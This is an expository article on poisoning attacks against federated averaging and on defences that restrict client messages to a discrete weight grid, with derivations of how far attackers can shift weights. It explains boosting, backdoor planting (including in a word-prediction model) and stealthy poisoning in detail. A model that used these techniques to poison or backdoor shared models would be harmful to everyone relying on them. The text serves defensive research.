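# Restricting model weights to a small discrete grid as a defence against poisoning in federated averaging

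## How federated averaging works and why one client can move it anywhere

Federated averaging trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server. The server replaces the shared model with the average of what the clients sent, including any false numbers. One proposed defence lets clients send only a few fixed values, such as −1 and +1, for each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output). How much this restriction helps depends on how much harm an unrestricted client can do.

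*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging at Google, with phones in mind. Phones hold typed messages and photographs that could improve word suggestions or image search, but this data is private and often bulky, so it makes sense to send the model to the phones. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists later uses, including next-word prediction in Google's keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating for small firms at the Chinese bank WeBank.

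### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, often hundreds or thousands of them. A single round goes as follows.

1. The server picks M clients, usually a random sample of everyone enrolled, and sends them the current weights w.
2. Each client starts from w and trains on its own data. For a small batch of examples it computes how the model's error depends on each weight, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and moves on to the next batch. It makes one or more passes through its data in this way.
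3. Client k sends its trained weights, x_k, to the server.
4. The server averages the M messages weight by weight. The result is the shared model for the next round.

If every client counts equally, the last step is

w_new = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_M) / M

McMahan and colleagues instead weighted each client by its number of training examples, n_k:

w_new = (n_1·x_1 + n_2·x_2 + … + n_M·x_M) / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_M)

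The choice of weights matters when clients hold different amounts of data. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), where ten clients adapt a classifier of hand-drawn sketches, the smallest client holds 1,015 drawings and the largest 1,890, so weighting by size gives them about 7 and 14 per cent of the average. Many studies of attacks weight all clients equally, as Zhang and colleagues do throughout.

In some systems, clients send only the change x_k − w, and the server adds the average change to w. With equal weights and a full server step, this gives the same new model as averaging the x_k directly. Zhang and colleagues found that several papers that claim to use federated averaging use this variant instead.

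When each client takes exactly one training step on all its data, the data-weighted average of the clients' weights equals one ordinary step on the pooled data. With many local steps that equality fails, so the evidence that averaging works has to come from experiments. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. Averaging them gave a bad model when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging starts all clients from the same weights in each round. The extra local training reduces communication, and the 2016 experiments needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a method that averages after every step.

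The same paper mentions clients that "send corrupted updates" and sets the problem aside as beyond its scope.

### Attackers and their aims

Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, state the assumptions that most research on the problem now shares. The server is honest, but up to f of the M clients in a round are malicious and can replace their results with anything. They may coordinate, and they may know the current shared model, which the server sends them. The attacker share is f/M; Shome and Eiers test 9 malicious clients among 25, a share of 36 per cent. Defences that look for a majority pattern also need f to stay below M/2, because a malicious majority can define what looks normal.

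*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) uses an older and harsher threat model, in which the attackers also know every honest message before they choose their own. "Byzantine" is the distributed computing term for a participant that may behave arbitrarily. The paper also gives an example of why the threat model should include collusion. Suppose the server keeps only the message with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One attacker gains little from this rule, but two can beat it. One sends a message so remote that it pulls the mean of all messages away from the honest ones, and the other sends that mean, which has the smallest total squared distance by construction.

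The server never receives the clients' data. Many proposals also combine federated averaging with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that prevents the server from inspecting individual messages. The server then cannot trace an odd result to the client that caused it.

These attacks are called poisoning, and they take two forms. In data poisoning, a malicious client follows the prescribed training procedure but uses altered examples. In label flipping, for instance, it relabels its pictures of one class as another. In model poisoning, the client sends whatever numbers it chooses. These can include any update that training on bad data would produce, so model poisoning gives an attacker every option that data poisoning does, and many more.

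Attackers also differ in their aims. Some want the model to perform badly for everyone, which ordinary accuracy monitoring usually reveals, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model err on inputs the attacker chose and behave normally on the rest, so a routine accuracy test does not detect it. NIST uses "backdoor" only when the inputs carry a trigger, such as a small patch in an image. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) also use the term for attacks on unmodified inputs. For example, the attacker may want the model to label every photograph of a car with a racing stripe as a bird.

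### The message that sets the average

Take equal weights and a single attacker who wants the new model to have exactly the weights u. Write S for the sum of the other M − 1 messages. If the attacker sends x, the server computes (S + x)/M. Setting this equal to u and solving gives

x = M·u − S

Since u was arbitrary, the attacker can obtain any model at all, and in one round.

Ten clients take part, and for one weight the nine honest ones send values that sum to 2.7, an average of 0.3. The attacker wants the shared weight to be 5. Sending 5 would give an average of only (2.7 + 5)/10 = 0.77. The attacker instead sends 10 × 5 − 2.7 = 47.3, which makes the average (2.7 + 47.3)/10 = 5. The attacker repeats this calculation for every weight in the network, possibly millions of times, and sends all the results in one message.

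Blanchard and colleagues proved the general result. Let the server form any linear combination of the messages, λ_1·x_1 + … + λ_M·x_M, with fixed coefficients that are all different from zero. Then one malicious client, say the last, obtains any output u by sending

x_M = (u − λ_1·x_1 − … − λ_(M−1)·x_(M−1)) / λ_M

The paper states this result for gradients, the step directions that clients compute in an earlier form of distributed training, but the algebra holds whatever the numbers represent. The result covers both versions of federated averaging, one where λ_k is 1/M and one where it is the client's share of the data. An attacker with a small coefficient can compensate by sending a larger number. Where clients report their own data sizes, an attacker can also inflate its coefficient. The server could block the attack by setting the attacker's coefficient to zero, but it would have to know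 which client is the attacker.

Adding honest clients does not stop this attack either, because the attacker can send a larger number. With 1,000 clients and the same honest average of 0.3, the attacker who solves the equation sends 4,700.3 and again gets 5. The required number grows in proportion to M, but a standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold values up to about 10^38. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2022) write in *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* that a lone attacker's impact fades as the number of participants grows, because averaging offsets it. This is true of an attacker who sends a value of ordinary size, like the naive 5 above, but not of one who increases the value with M.

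Colluding attackers can split the required total between them. If two of the ten clients are malicious and the eight honest messages sum to 2.4, the pair must send 47.6 in total, or 23.8 each, which is less conspicuous than 47.3 from one client.

A faulty client can also ruin a round by accident if it returns enormous numbers. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the published version of the proof, lists software bugs and network delays among the causes of arbitrary messages.

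### Boosting without knowing the other messages

The exact formula needs S, and a real attacker will rarely know what the honest clients are about to send. An approximation works nearly as well. Late in training the honest clients change the model little, and their changes partly cancel, so each honest message is close to the current weights w. Replacing S by (M − 1)·w turns the attacker's formula into

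x ≈ w + M·(u − w)

The attacker multiplies the change it wants by the number of clients and adds the result to the current model. If the shared weight in the example is 0.3, the attacker sends 0.3 + 10 × 4.7 = 47.3, the same message as before. If the honest clients then send values that sum to 3.0 instead of the expected 2.7, the shared weight becomes 5.03 instead of 5, because averaging divides any error in the guess about S by M.

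Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, call this multiplication "boosting". If the average weights clients by data size, the factor is the total number of examples in the round divided by the number the attacker holds, as *Attack of the Tails* (2020) explains. For the smallest client in *Federated Art Chase*, it would be about 13.5 rather than 10.

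Boosting worked in early experiments. Bhagoji and colleagues placed one attacker among ten clients training a classifier of clothing images. The attacker could not see the other clients' messages and did not account for them. It trained its copy of the model to label one sandal as a sneaker, then multiplied its change by ten. After the third round, the shared model labelled the sandal a sneaker with high confidence and still performed well on the validation images.

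Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor with one attack in a single round. Their image task had 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The server applied a deliberately small step, so the attacker had to multiply its update by 100 instead of ten. Accuracy on the backdoor jumped immediately to almost 100 per cent and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task did not fall. Poisoned data without boosting failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, 8 attackers who boosted their updates did as well as 400 who only poisoned their data.

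Later work shows that boosting is not always the best attack on a defended server. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where all clients take part in every round and the server uses one of many defences, plain data poisoning with an image trigger reached an average success rate of 73 per cent on handwritten digits. The boosted attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 58 per cent and did far more damage to ordinary accuracy, which makes it easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to settings that the attacker must retune for each task. NIST adds that most backdoors fade if the malicious clients stop taking part. Against an undefended average, however, the algebra shows that one client can move the result anywhere, so NIST's observation that attacks on general accuracy "usually require a large percentage of clients" cannot apply to a server that averages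 every update it receives without checking it.

### Families of defence

Defences limit one client's influence on the average at different stages. Some discard outliers after the clients have sent their messages. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed along with their proof, scores each message by its squared distances to its M − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the one with the lowest score. It requires an upper limit on the number of attackers in advance (Kritharakis et al., 2025, *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*). MultiKrum, a popular variant that averages several low-scoring messages, had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Other servers replace the mean of each weight with the median, which would stay near 0.3 in the example if the honest values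 cluster there, however large the tenth value. Clipping shrinks any message above a maximum size but leaves its values continuous. All of these methods accept arbitrary numbers before processing them, and an attacker who knows the rule can shape a message to pass it. Discretisation instead restricts what a client may send. The server fixes a grid, which is a finite set of permitted values for each weight, so a client limited to −1 and +1 cannot send 47.3.

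## Putting weights on a grid: rounding rules and what clients send

Local training produces continuous weights such as 0.3. A client that may send only a few fixed values therefore needs a rule for converting its weights before it sends them. The usual grid consists of k equally spaced values from −a to +a, and a is the range of the grid. Neighbouring values lie a distance

Δ = 2a / (k − 1)

apart. With a = 1, a two-value grid contains −1 and +1, and a five-value grid contains −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A client needs one bit per weight to pick one of two values and three bits to pick one of five, compared with 32 bits for an ordinary floating-point number. Most of the rounding rules in use come from research on saving bandwidth and had nothing to do with attackers at first.

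If training pushes a weight outside the range, the client moves it to the nearer end. With a = 1, a weight of 1.4 becomes 1. This error of 0.4 is always downward, so averaging does not remove it if many clients' training produces 1.4. Inside the range, the size and direction of the error depend on the rounding rule.

### Nearest-value and stochastic rounding

Under nearest-value rounding, the client sends the grid value closest to its weight, so 0.3 becomes 0.5 on the five-value grid and +1 on the two-value grid. The error on one message never exceeds half the grid spacing, but averaging may not reduce it. If all clients hold 0.3 and use the two-value grid, they all send +1 and the server computes an average of 1, whether there are 100 clients or 1,100.

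Stochastic rounding avoids this by making the choice random. Croci, Fasi and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic rounding*, trace the idea to proposals for computer arithmetic in the 1950s. Let L and U be the grid values just below and just above the weight w. The client sends

U with probability (w − L)/Δ

L with probability (U − w)/Δ

so the nearer value is the more likely one. On a two-value grid L is −a and U is +a, and the probability of sending +a is (w + a)/(2a). For w = 0.3 and a = 1 this is 1.3/2 = 0.65.

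The rule is unbiased, which means that the expected message equals the original weight. To prove it, multiply each value by its probability and add:

U·(w − L)/Δ + L·(U − w)/Δ = w·(U − L)/Δ = w

The terms in U·L cancel, and U − L is the spacing Δ. In the example, 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × (−1) = 0.3.

The variance is the expected squared error:

(U − w)²·(w − L)/Δ + (w − L)²·(U − w)/Δ = (w − L)·(U − w)

For two values, this product is (w + a)(a − w) = a² − w². For any number of values, it is largest when w lies halfway between its neighbours, where it equals Δ²/4, a quarter of the squared spacing, or a²/(k − 1)² in terms of the range. *Distributed Mean Estimation with Limited Communication* (Suresh, Yu and colleagues, 2016) derives the same exact variance for two values and the same limit of Δ²/4 for k values.

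If M clients hold the same weight and round it independently, the variance of their average is the variance of one message divided by M. The table shows this variance for a weight of 0.3 and a range of 1.

| Values on the grid | Bits per weight | Nearest-value rounding sends | Stochastic rounding sends | Variance of one message | Standard deviation of the mean of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 with probability 0.65, otherwise −1 | 0.91 | 0.095 |
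| 3 | 2 | 0 | +1 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | 0.21 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.06 | 0.024 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

When the clients' weights differ, the server's average is still an unbiased estimate of their true mean, and its variance is the clients' average variance divided by M. The division by M requires clients to round independently. If they all used the same random number, all those holding 0.3 would round it the same way, and their errors would not cancel. For independent samples from one distribution, *Robust Mean Estimation under Quantization* (2026) proves that the sampling error of a plain average of suitably quantised samples shrinks with the number of samples at the best rate achievable without quantisation.

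Stochastic rounding does worse than nearest-value rounding on a single message. *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision* notes that its error can approach a full grid spacing. This happens when a weight is almost on a grid value and the client rounds it to the other neighbour. For a weight of 0.3 on the two-value grid, the expected squared error is 0.91, compared with 0.7² = 0.49 for nearest-value rounding. But averaging the messages from two clients that both hold 0.3 lowers the stochastic figure to 0.455, while the nearest-value figure stays at 0.49.

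Nearest-value errors can also cancel if the clients' weights are spread out. On the five-value grid, 0.1 and 0.4 become 0 and 0.5, and their average is still 0.25. This cancellation depends on chance, though, and is unlikely on the two-value grid, where 0.1 and 0.9 both become +1 and their average rises from 0.5 to 1.

Nearest-value rounding also loses small steps. Suppose a client starts a round at 0.5 on the five-value grid and trains its weight to 0.6. Nearest-value rounding returns the weight to 0.5, erasing the change. The same can happen in every later round. Croci and colleagues call this stagnation. Under stochastic rounding, the client sends 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.5 with probability 0.8, which gives 0.6 on average.

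Early experiments in federated averaging are consistent with the algebra. Zheng, Shen and Chen (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Uplink and Downlink Communications for Federated Learning*, found that stochastic rounding gave better final accuracy and faster training than nearest-value rounding, even with fewer bits. With nearest-value rounding, more clients per round sometimes made the model worse. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the bias builds up, but did not test this.

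Wang and Berg (2024), in *Towards Federated Learning with on-device Training and Communication in 8-bit Floating Point*, compared the rounding rules on a much finer grid, the values that an 8-bit floating-point number can take. Ten of 100 clients took part in each of 1,000 rounds, and the task was to sort photographs into 100 classes. A small network reached 38.0 per cent accuracy when clients and server used nearest-value rounding for their messages, and 44.8 per cent when they used stochastic rounding. A larger network reached 62.5 and 64.0 per cent. Nearest-value rounding did better inside each client's own training, by 0.7 and 1.0 points. The network there uses its rounded weights immediately, without averaging them across clients, so it benefits from the smaller error that nearest-value rounding makes on each weight.

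Wang and Berg also warn that their convergence proof fails for biased messages and that training can diverge. A biased rule needs a correction such as error feedback, in which each client stores its rounding error and adds it to its next message. Random rules can also work poorly. *Optimizing the Communication-Accuracy Trade-off in Federated Learning with Rate-Distortion Theory* (2022) also tried dithered rounding, another unbiased method that uses random noise, and rejected it. On coarse grids it was so noisy that training needed smaller steps and slowed down.

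### The range and the noise

The two-value variance a² − w² is largest for weights near zero. For a weight of 0.05 on the grid of −1 and +1, the average of 100 clients has a standard deviation of 0.1, twice the weight itself. Reducing the range to 0.1 cuts this to about 0.009, but every weight above 0.1 is then clipped to the end of the range, which introduces a one-sided error.

One range rarely suits a whole network. Zheng and colleagues plotted the weights of a trained image classifier and found that their spread differed greatly between layers. They therefore gave each layer its own scale in the model sent from the server to the clients, set so that about 90 per cent of the layer's values fell below a chosen limit. Suresh and colleagues let each client use its own smallest and largest entries as the two permitted values and send these two numbers along with the bits. This compresses well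 but is useless as a defence, because an attacker can report a largest entry of a million. The server has to fix the grid itself to limit attackers.

Dai, Ma and Sun (2021) proposed two-value rounding as a defence under the name FedDiscrete. Each client turns its weights into a vector that contains only two different values, and the server still obtains an unbiased estimate of the original weights. If the permitted values are −a and +a and the client sends +a with probability q, the expected message is q·a − (1 − q)·a = (2q − 1)·a. For the estimate to be unbiased, this must equal the original weight w, so q = (w + a)/(2a), which is the stochastic rule from above. Any unbiased method with these two values must use this probability, so the remaining choice is which two values to use.

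Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also use the name FedDiscrete for an unrelated defence in *Defense Method Against Poisoning Attacks in Cloud-edge Federated Learning Systems*. Their clients score the network's connections and send a ranking of them.

The two values need not lie at the ends of the weights' own range. Sun, Qian and Chen (2020), in *LDP-FL*, whose first author also worked on the 2021 FedDiscrete, put them further out to protect privacy. Under plain stochastic rounding with a = 1, a client whose weight is −1 never sends +1, so the message +1 rules that weight out. Sun and colleagues wanted every message to be possible for every weight, and its probabilities under any two weights to differ by a factor of at most e^ε. A small ε means strong privacy. For weights between −r and +r, their clients send either −B or +B, where

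B = r·(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

and choose between them with the same unbiased rule. With r = 1 and ε = 1, B is about 2.16. A client holding 0.3 sends +2.16 with probability 0.57 and −2.16 otherwise. The expected message is still 0.3, but the variance is now 2.16² − 0.3², about 4.6, and the mean of 100 clients has a standard deviation of 0.21 instead of 0.095. Privacy also works against robustness here, because an attacker may send ±2.16 too. At ε = 10, which Sun and colleagues used for their hardest image task, B is almost exactly 1 and both costs nearly disappear, along with most of the privacy.

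### Training weights that suit the grid

The methods so far round the weights that ordinary training produces, wherever they lie. *Federated Learning via Plurality Vote* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2021) introduced FedVote, which trains weights that are meant to end up close to −1 or +1. For every weight in the network, each client keeps a hidden weight h, a continuous number that training can move in small steps. The network uses tanh(3h/2) as the weight, where tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number into the interval between −1 and +1.

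A client's part in one round runs as follows.

1. For each weight, the client receives from the server the share p of clients that sent +1 in the previous round.
2. It computes the average vote, 2p − 1, and finds the hidden weight that produces it by solving tanh(3h/2) = 2p − 1.
3. It trains the hidden weights on its own data, for 40 steps in the experiments, with a batch of 100 examples at each step.
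4. It squashes the trained hidden weights, rounds the results stochastically to −1 or +1, and sends them.

Suppose 65 per cent of clients sent +1 for some weight and the rest sent −1. The average vote is 0.3, and the hidden weight that gives 0.3 is about 0.21. If local training raises it by 0.2, the squashed weight becomes 0.54 and the client sends +1 with probability 0.77. The client doesn't send the change of 0.2 itself, but the change makes a +1 vote more likely, which affects the vote share across many clients. A unanimous vote would require an infinite hidden weight, so Yue and colleagues keep p, the share of +1 votes, between 0.001 and 0.999.

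The rounding is unbiased, so the expected average vote equals the average of the clients' squashed weights. Yue and colleagues therefore describe FedVote as federated averaging of the squashed weights plus rounding noise, and they add a reputation system for rounds with attackers. With a = 1, the two-value formula gives a rounding variance of 0.91 for a squashed weight of 0.3, 0.19 for 0.9, and zero for −1 or 1. The total variance for a network with d weights is d minus the sum of the squared squashed weights, so training that moves the squashed weights towards −1 or 1 also makes the messages more accurate.

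A steeper S-curve moves the squashed weights towards −1 and +1 faster. It also flattens sooner, which slows training because a change in the input h barely affects the network where the curve is flat. Yue and colleagues varied the factor inside the tanh, which sets the steepness, on a task of classifying clothing images with similar data at every client, and measured accuracy after 20 rounds. At a factor of 0.5, replacing the squashed weights by −1 and +1 lowered accuracy from 90.7 to 88.7 per cent. At 1.5, the value they adopted, the drop was 0.2 percentage points. At 10 there was no drop, but both versions reached only 88.2 per cent.

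Some parts of a network work poorly with coarse values. FedVote keeps the final layer in floating point, but clients generate it from a shared random seed and never train it, so they do not need to send it. Yue and colleagues also removed the trainable parameters from the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers. Clients therefore send no continuous weights. A three-value version adds 0 to the grid and rounds as in the second row of the table above, but it needs a second bit per weight.

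### Restricting the weights or restricting the changes

FedVote and the 2021 version of FedDiscrete both use a weight grid, which restricts the weights themselves to the permitted values. An update grid restricts only the change that a client makes during the round.

The simplest update grid keeps only the direction of each change. In SignFed, a method from *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2020), clients send +1 for a weight that training raised and −1 for one that it lowered. This is nearest-value rounding on two values, so it is biased. If nine clients raise a weight by 0.01 and a tenth lowers it by 0.2, the mean change is negative (−0.011), but the average sign is positive (+0.8). A private variant of SignFed adds random whole-number noise to each sign before encryption. Its messages are still discrete, but they can be integers of any size.

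Update grids can be much more precise than weight grids for the same number of bits. When Zheng and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, the updates spanned a range about ten times smaller than the weights did. The variance limit a²/(k − 1)² grows with the square of the range, so it was about 100 times smaller for the updates. A weight grid would need about 100 times as many clients to get the same reduction from averaging. The advantage grows during training as the updates shrink. The share of updates below 0.00009 rose from 35 per cent in round 10 to 90 per cent by round 500.

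As training proceeds, the changes that clients report shrink, but the rounding noise from a fixed weight grid stays the same. Zheng and colleagues proved that federated averaging with a weight grid still converges at its usual speed if the number of bits per weight grows with the logarithm of the round number. With an update grid, whose range can shrink along with the changes, a constant number of bits is enough. Their proofs assume that the training error has a single valley, which is not true of neural networks, but an experiment also favoured adding bits during training. On a photograph classification task, they started a weight grid at one bit, moved to two bits in round 151 and to three in round 451. This schedule averaged two bits per weight and ended with higher accuracy than a constant two bits.

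Yue and colleagues argue for the opposite choice. They calculate that the rounding error grows in proportion to the number of weights d in FedVote, but in proportion to d^1.5 in a common method that rounds updates. Much of this difference arises because the common method rounds each change to zero or to plus or minus the length of the entire update vector. In a network with a million weights that all change by the same amount s, that length is 1,000·s, so for each weight a client reports a change of 1,000·s with probability 1/1,000 and zero otherwise. An update grid with a range close to the largest single change would be far less noisy. FedVote also trains its weights for their grid, unlike the method of Zheng and colleagues. The two results are compatible, and neither shows that one kind of grid is always more precise.

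Weight grids and update grids also constrain the shared model differently. With a weight grid of range 1, a shared weight can move from 0.3 to anywhere between −1 and +1 in a single round if all clients agree, but it can never reach 5, the attacker's target in the earlier example. With an update grid of range 0.01, the weight moves by at most 0.01 per round, but it can move in the same direction every round, so 470 rounds of unanimous votes would take it from 0.3 to 5.

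An honest server may want the freedom to use weights outside the grid's range. For instance, a model trained earlier without a grid may already have such weights. It can be used unchanged with an update grid, but not with a weight grid. However, updates require the server to keep the previous model, and Zheng and colleagues point out that a server that deletes old models for privacy reasons cannot use updates.

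## The bound on how far attackers can shift each weight

On a weight grid an attacker can no longer send 47.3, but it still chooses freely among the permitted values, for every weight and in every round. Suppose the server counts all M clients equally and accepts only values between −a and +a. If one client sends x′ instead of x, the average changes by

(x′ − x)/M

Both values lie between −a and +a, so they differ by at most 2a, and the average moves by at most 2a/M. If f clients change their messages, their effects add up, which gives the per-weight bound:

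shift ≤ 2af/M

With 100 clients and a range of 1, one attacker can shift a weight by at most 0.02, and ten attackers by at most 0.2. The shift is this large only if the attackers' honest values would all have been at one end of the grid and they send the value at the other end instead.

*One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (Lan, Xiao and Zhang, 2025) proves the same bound for an update grid by counting votes. Each client sends one bit per weight, and if N of the M clients vote for an increase, the server changes the weight by b·(2N − M)/M, where b is the range. Attackers who make up a share β of the clients can alter N by at most βM, so they can shift the change by at most 2βb.

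### Distance from the honest mean

The bound above compares the average with what it would have been if the attackers had behaved honestly, which nobody can observe. A more useful reference point is the mean of the honest messages. Call it h, and call the mean of the attackers' messages z. Then

average = (1 − f/M)·h + (f/M)·z

*On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2024) splits ordinary federated averaging into an honest and a malicious part in the same way, but there z has no limit. On a grid, it lies between −a and +a. Subtracting h from both sides gives

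average − h = (f/M)·(z − h)

and the right-hand side is largest when the attackers all send the end of the grid that is farther from h:

distance from the honest mean ≤ (f/M)·(a + |h|)

This shift is never more than 2af/M, because |h| is at most a, and it is about half that when the honest mean is near zero. In the earlier example, one attacker among ten clients moved a weight from 0.3 to 5. With weights restricted to the grid, the same attacker can move it to 0.17 by sending −1, a shift of 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.13, or to 0.37 by sending +1.

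Attackers can shift weights near the ends of the grid the most, but those weights are also the least likely to change sign. If all the honest clients send +1, ten attackers among 100 clients can pull the average down to 0.8, which is still positive. If the honest mean is 0.05, the same ten attackers can shift it by only 0.105, but that makes it negative, at −0.055. This favours methods such as FedVote, which trains its weights to lie close to −1 or +1.

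A single attacker can ruin an ordinary average by sending a huge number, but FedVote does not allow this, even without its reputation system. Yue and colleagues are more pessimistic about this plain version of FedVote, reasoning that it equals federated averaging in expectation, that federated averaging cannot tolerate a single attacker, and that plain FedVote should therefore do similarly badly against several. However, one attacker among the 31 clients in their main test of attacks could shift a weight by at most 2/31, or 0.065. The 15 attackers they used could shift it by up to 0.97, almost half the width of the grid. Their experiments also show the accuracy of plain FedVote falling rapidly as the number of attackers grows. A limit proportional to the number of attackers is consistent with plain FedVote tolerating a few attackers but failing against many.

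### What widens the bound

The formulas assume that the server weights clients equally. If it weights them by data size, f/M becomes the attackers' share of the total weight, which they can raise by lying about their data sizes, as *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out. If 99 honest clients report 100 examples each and one attacker reports 9,900, the attacker has half the total weight, and its largest possible shift rises from 0.02 to 1.

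Privacy requires a wider range of permitted values, which also loosens the bound. The private method of Sun and colleagues uses permitted values of ±2.16, so ten attackers among 100 can shift a weight by up to 0.43 instead of 0.2. The update grid of Lan and colleagues has the same problem, because privacy requires its range to exceed the largest honest change by at least (1 + 1/ε)·Δ. Here Δ measures how much replacing one training example can alter a client's whole update. Their experiments use ε = 0.1, which makes the minimum margin 11Δ.

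*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) examines this trade-off in its simplest form. Each of n users holds either −1 or +1 and reports it truthfully with probability (1 + ε)/2, which is only slightly better than a coin toss when ε is small. To estimate the true mean, the server divides every report by ε, so an attacker who flips m reports from −1 to +1 moves the estimate by 2m/(εn). If the same m users only lied about their data and then followed the protocol, they would move the estimate by 2m/n on average, which is a tenth as far when ε = 0.1.

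### Many weights at once

The bound applies to each weight separately, and an attacker can use all of it on every weight at the same time. For a network with d weights, the total distance between the two averages is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. If every shift equals 2af/M, this is

2af√d/M

One attacker among 100 clients, with a range of 1 and a million weights, can shift the averaged weights by a total distance of at most 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. For a grid whose range differs between weights, Lan and colleagues give the corresponding limit as 2β times the length of the vector of ranges, where β is the fraction of clients that are attackers.

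Whether a shift of 20 is large depends on the length of the model's weight vector. If every honest mean is −1 or +1, a vector of a million weights has length 1,000, and the attacker can move it by up to 2 per cent of that. If every honest mean is instead −0.05 or +0.05, the vector has length 50. By the tighter formula, one attacker can then shift it by at most 0.01 × 1.05 × 1,000 = 10.5, or 21 per cent of its length. Ten attackers can shift it by up to 105, more than twice its length.

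The growth with √d comes from limiting each weight separately. Cheu and colleagues avoid it for vectors of limited total length, with a private protocol in which m dishonest users among n can move the estimated mean by about m/(εn), apart from logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of dimensions. But a message on the grid of −1 and +1 always has length √d, so something other than the grid would have to impose such a limit.

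Other defences also weaken as models grow. According to *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023), the final errors of earlier robust methods grow with the number of parameters. In signSGD, which is closely related to the update grid, clients send only the sign of each gradient entry and the server follows the majority. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) expects signSGD to have the same difficulties in very large models, but leaves open how much robustness it loses beyond what any distributed method would lose.

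The total distance the weights move does not determine the damage. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) notes that limiting the change in a model's parameters does not guarantee a small change in its error rate. A small shift that targets the output may do more harm than a shift of 10.5 spread over directions that barely affect it.

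### The attacker's leverage

On the grid of −1 and +1, clients can differ in influence even though every message has magnitude 1. An honest client whose weight is 0.05 sends −1 almost as often as +1, so it contributes only 0.05 on average. An attacker sends −1 every time, which offsets the expected contribution of twenty such clients. Five attackers among 100 clients are therefore enough to make the expected average negative, at (95 × 0.05 − 5) / 100 = −0.0025.

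A client that only poisons its data has the same influence if its training moves the weight all the way to −1, but ordinary local training starting from 0.05 will rarely move it that far in one round.

The most extreme permitted value is also hard to distinguish from an honest one. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) introduced an attack that calculates how far an attacker can change the parameters without detection, and so stays within the natural spread of honest messages. *FedSECA* (2024) defines each malicious entry in this attack as the honest mean minus z standard deviations, and sets z to 1 plus a margin in its experiments. For a weight of 0.05 on the two-value grid, the standard deviation of an honest message is almost exactly 1, so the value −1 lies 1.05 standard deviations below the mean. The stealthy attack is therefore practically the same as sending the most extreme permitted message.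 Nearly half of the honest clients also send −1, so the server cannot identify an attacker from its message for a single weight.

This leverage comes from stochastic rounding, and a rule that keeps only directions can remove it. In *RSA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018), clients send their full trained weights, but the server uses only the sign of the difference between its own weight and each client's. It takes a fixed step towards each client's weight and adds up the steps. If the server's weight is 0 and all honest clients hold 0.05, each honest client adds a full upward step, and an attacker can cancel only one of them. However, this method has the bias of sign rules described earlier.

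*Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation* (2022) has clients send these signs themselves and notes that honest and malicious clients have the same impact on each weight. This is true of a single message under either rule, but over many rounds it holds only if the honest clients agree on the direction. Otherwise, their steps cancel each other while the attackers' steps do not.

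Early experiments by Li and colleagues confirm that the size of the numbers attackers send stops mattering under RSA. In one test, 8 of the 20 clients were malicious and sent random numbers with a standard deviation of 10,000. Ordinary averaging failed on handwritten digits, but RSA did not. However, this is an easy test for a sign rule because random signs mostly cancel.

### Attackers against rounding noise

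Honest clients also disturb the average because they round at random. For weights near zero, the variance derived earlier implies that the mean of M messages has a standard deviation of about a/√M, while f attackers shift the mean by about af/M. The two are equal when f = √M. With 100 clients and a = 1, both are about 0.1 when there are ten attackers.

Adding clients reduces the noise but not the shift that a fixed share of attackers can cause. With 10,000 clients, the noise falls to 0.01, while attackers with a 10 per cent share still shift the weight by 0.1. At that size, 100 attackers, or 1 per cent, are enough to match the noise. Cheu and colleagues find the same pattern in private surveys, where the error without attackers is about 1/(ε√n) and m attackers add about m/(εn). They also prove that no protocol in which each user reports once, without interaction, can improve on the sum of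 these two terms by more than a constant factor. The convergence bound of Lan and colleagues also has a rounding and privacy term that shrinks as clients join and an attack term that depends on the attacker share.

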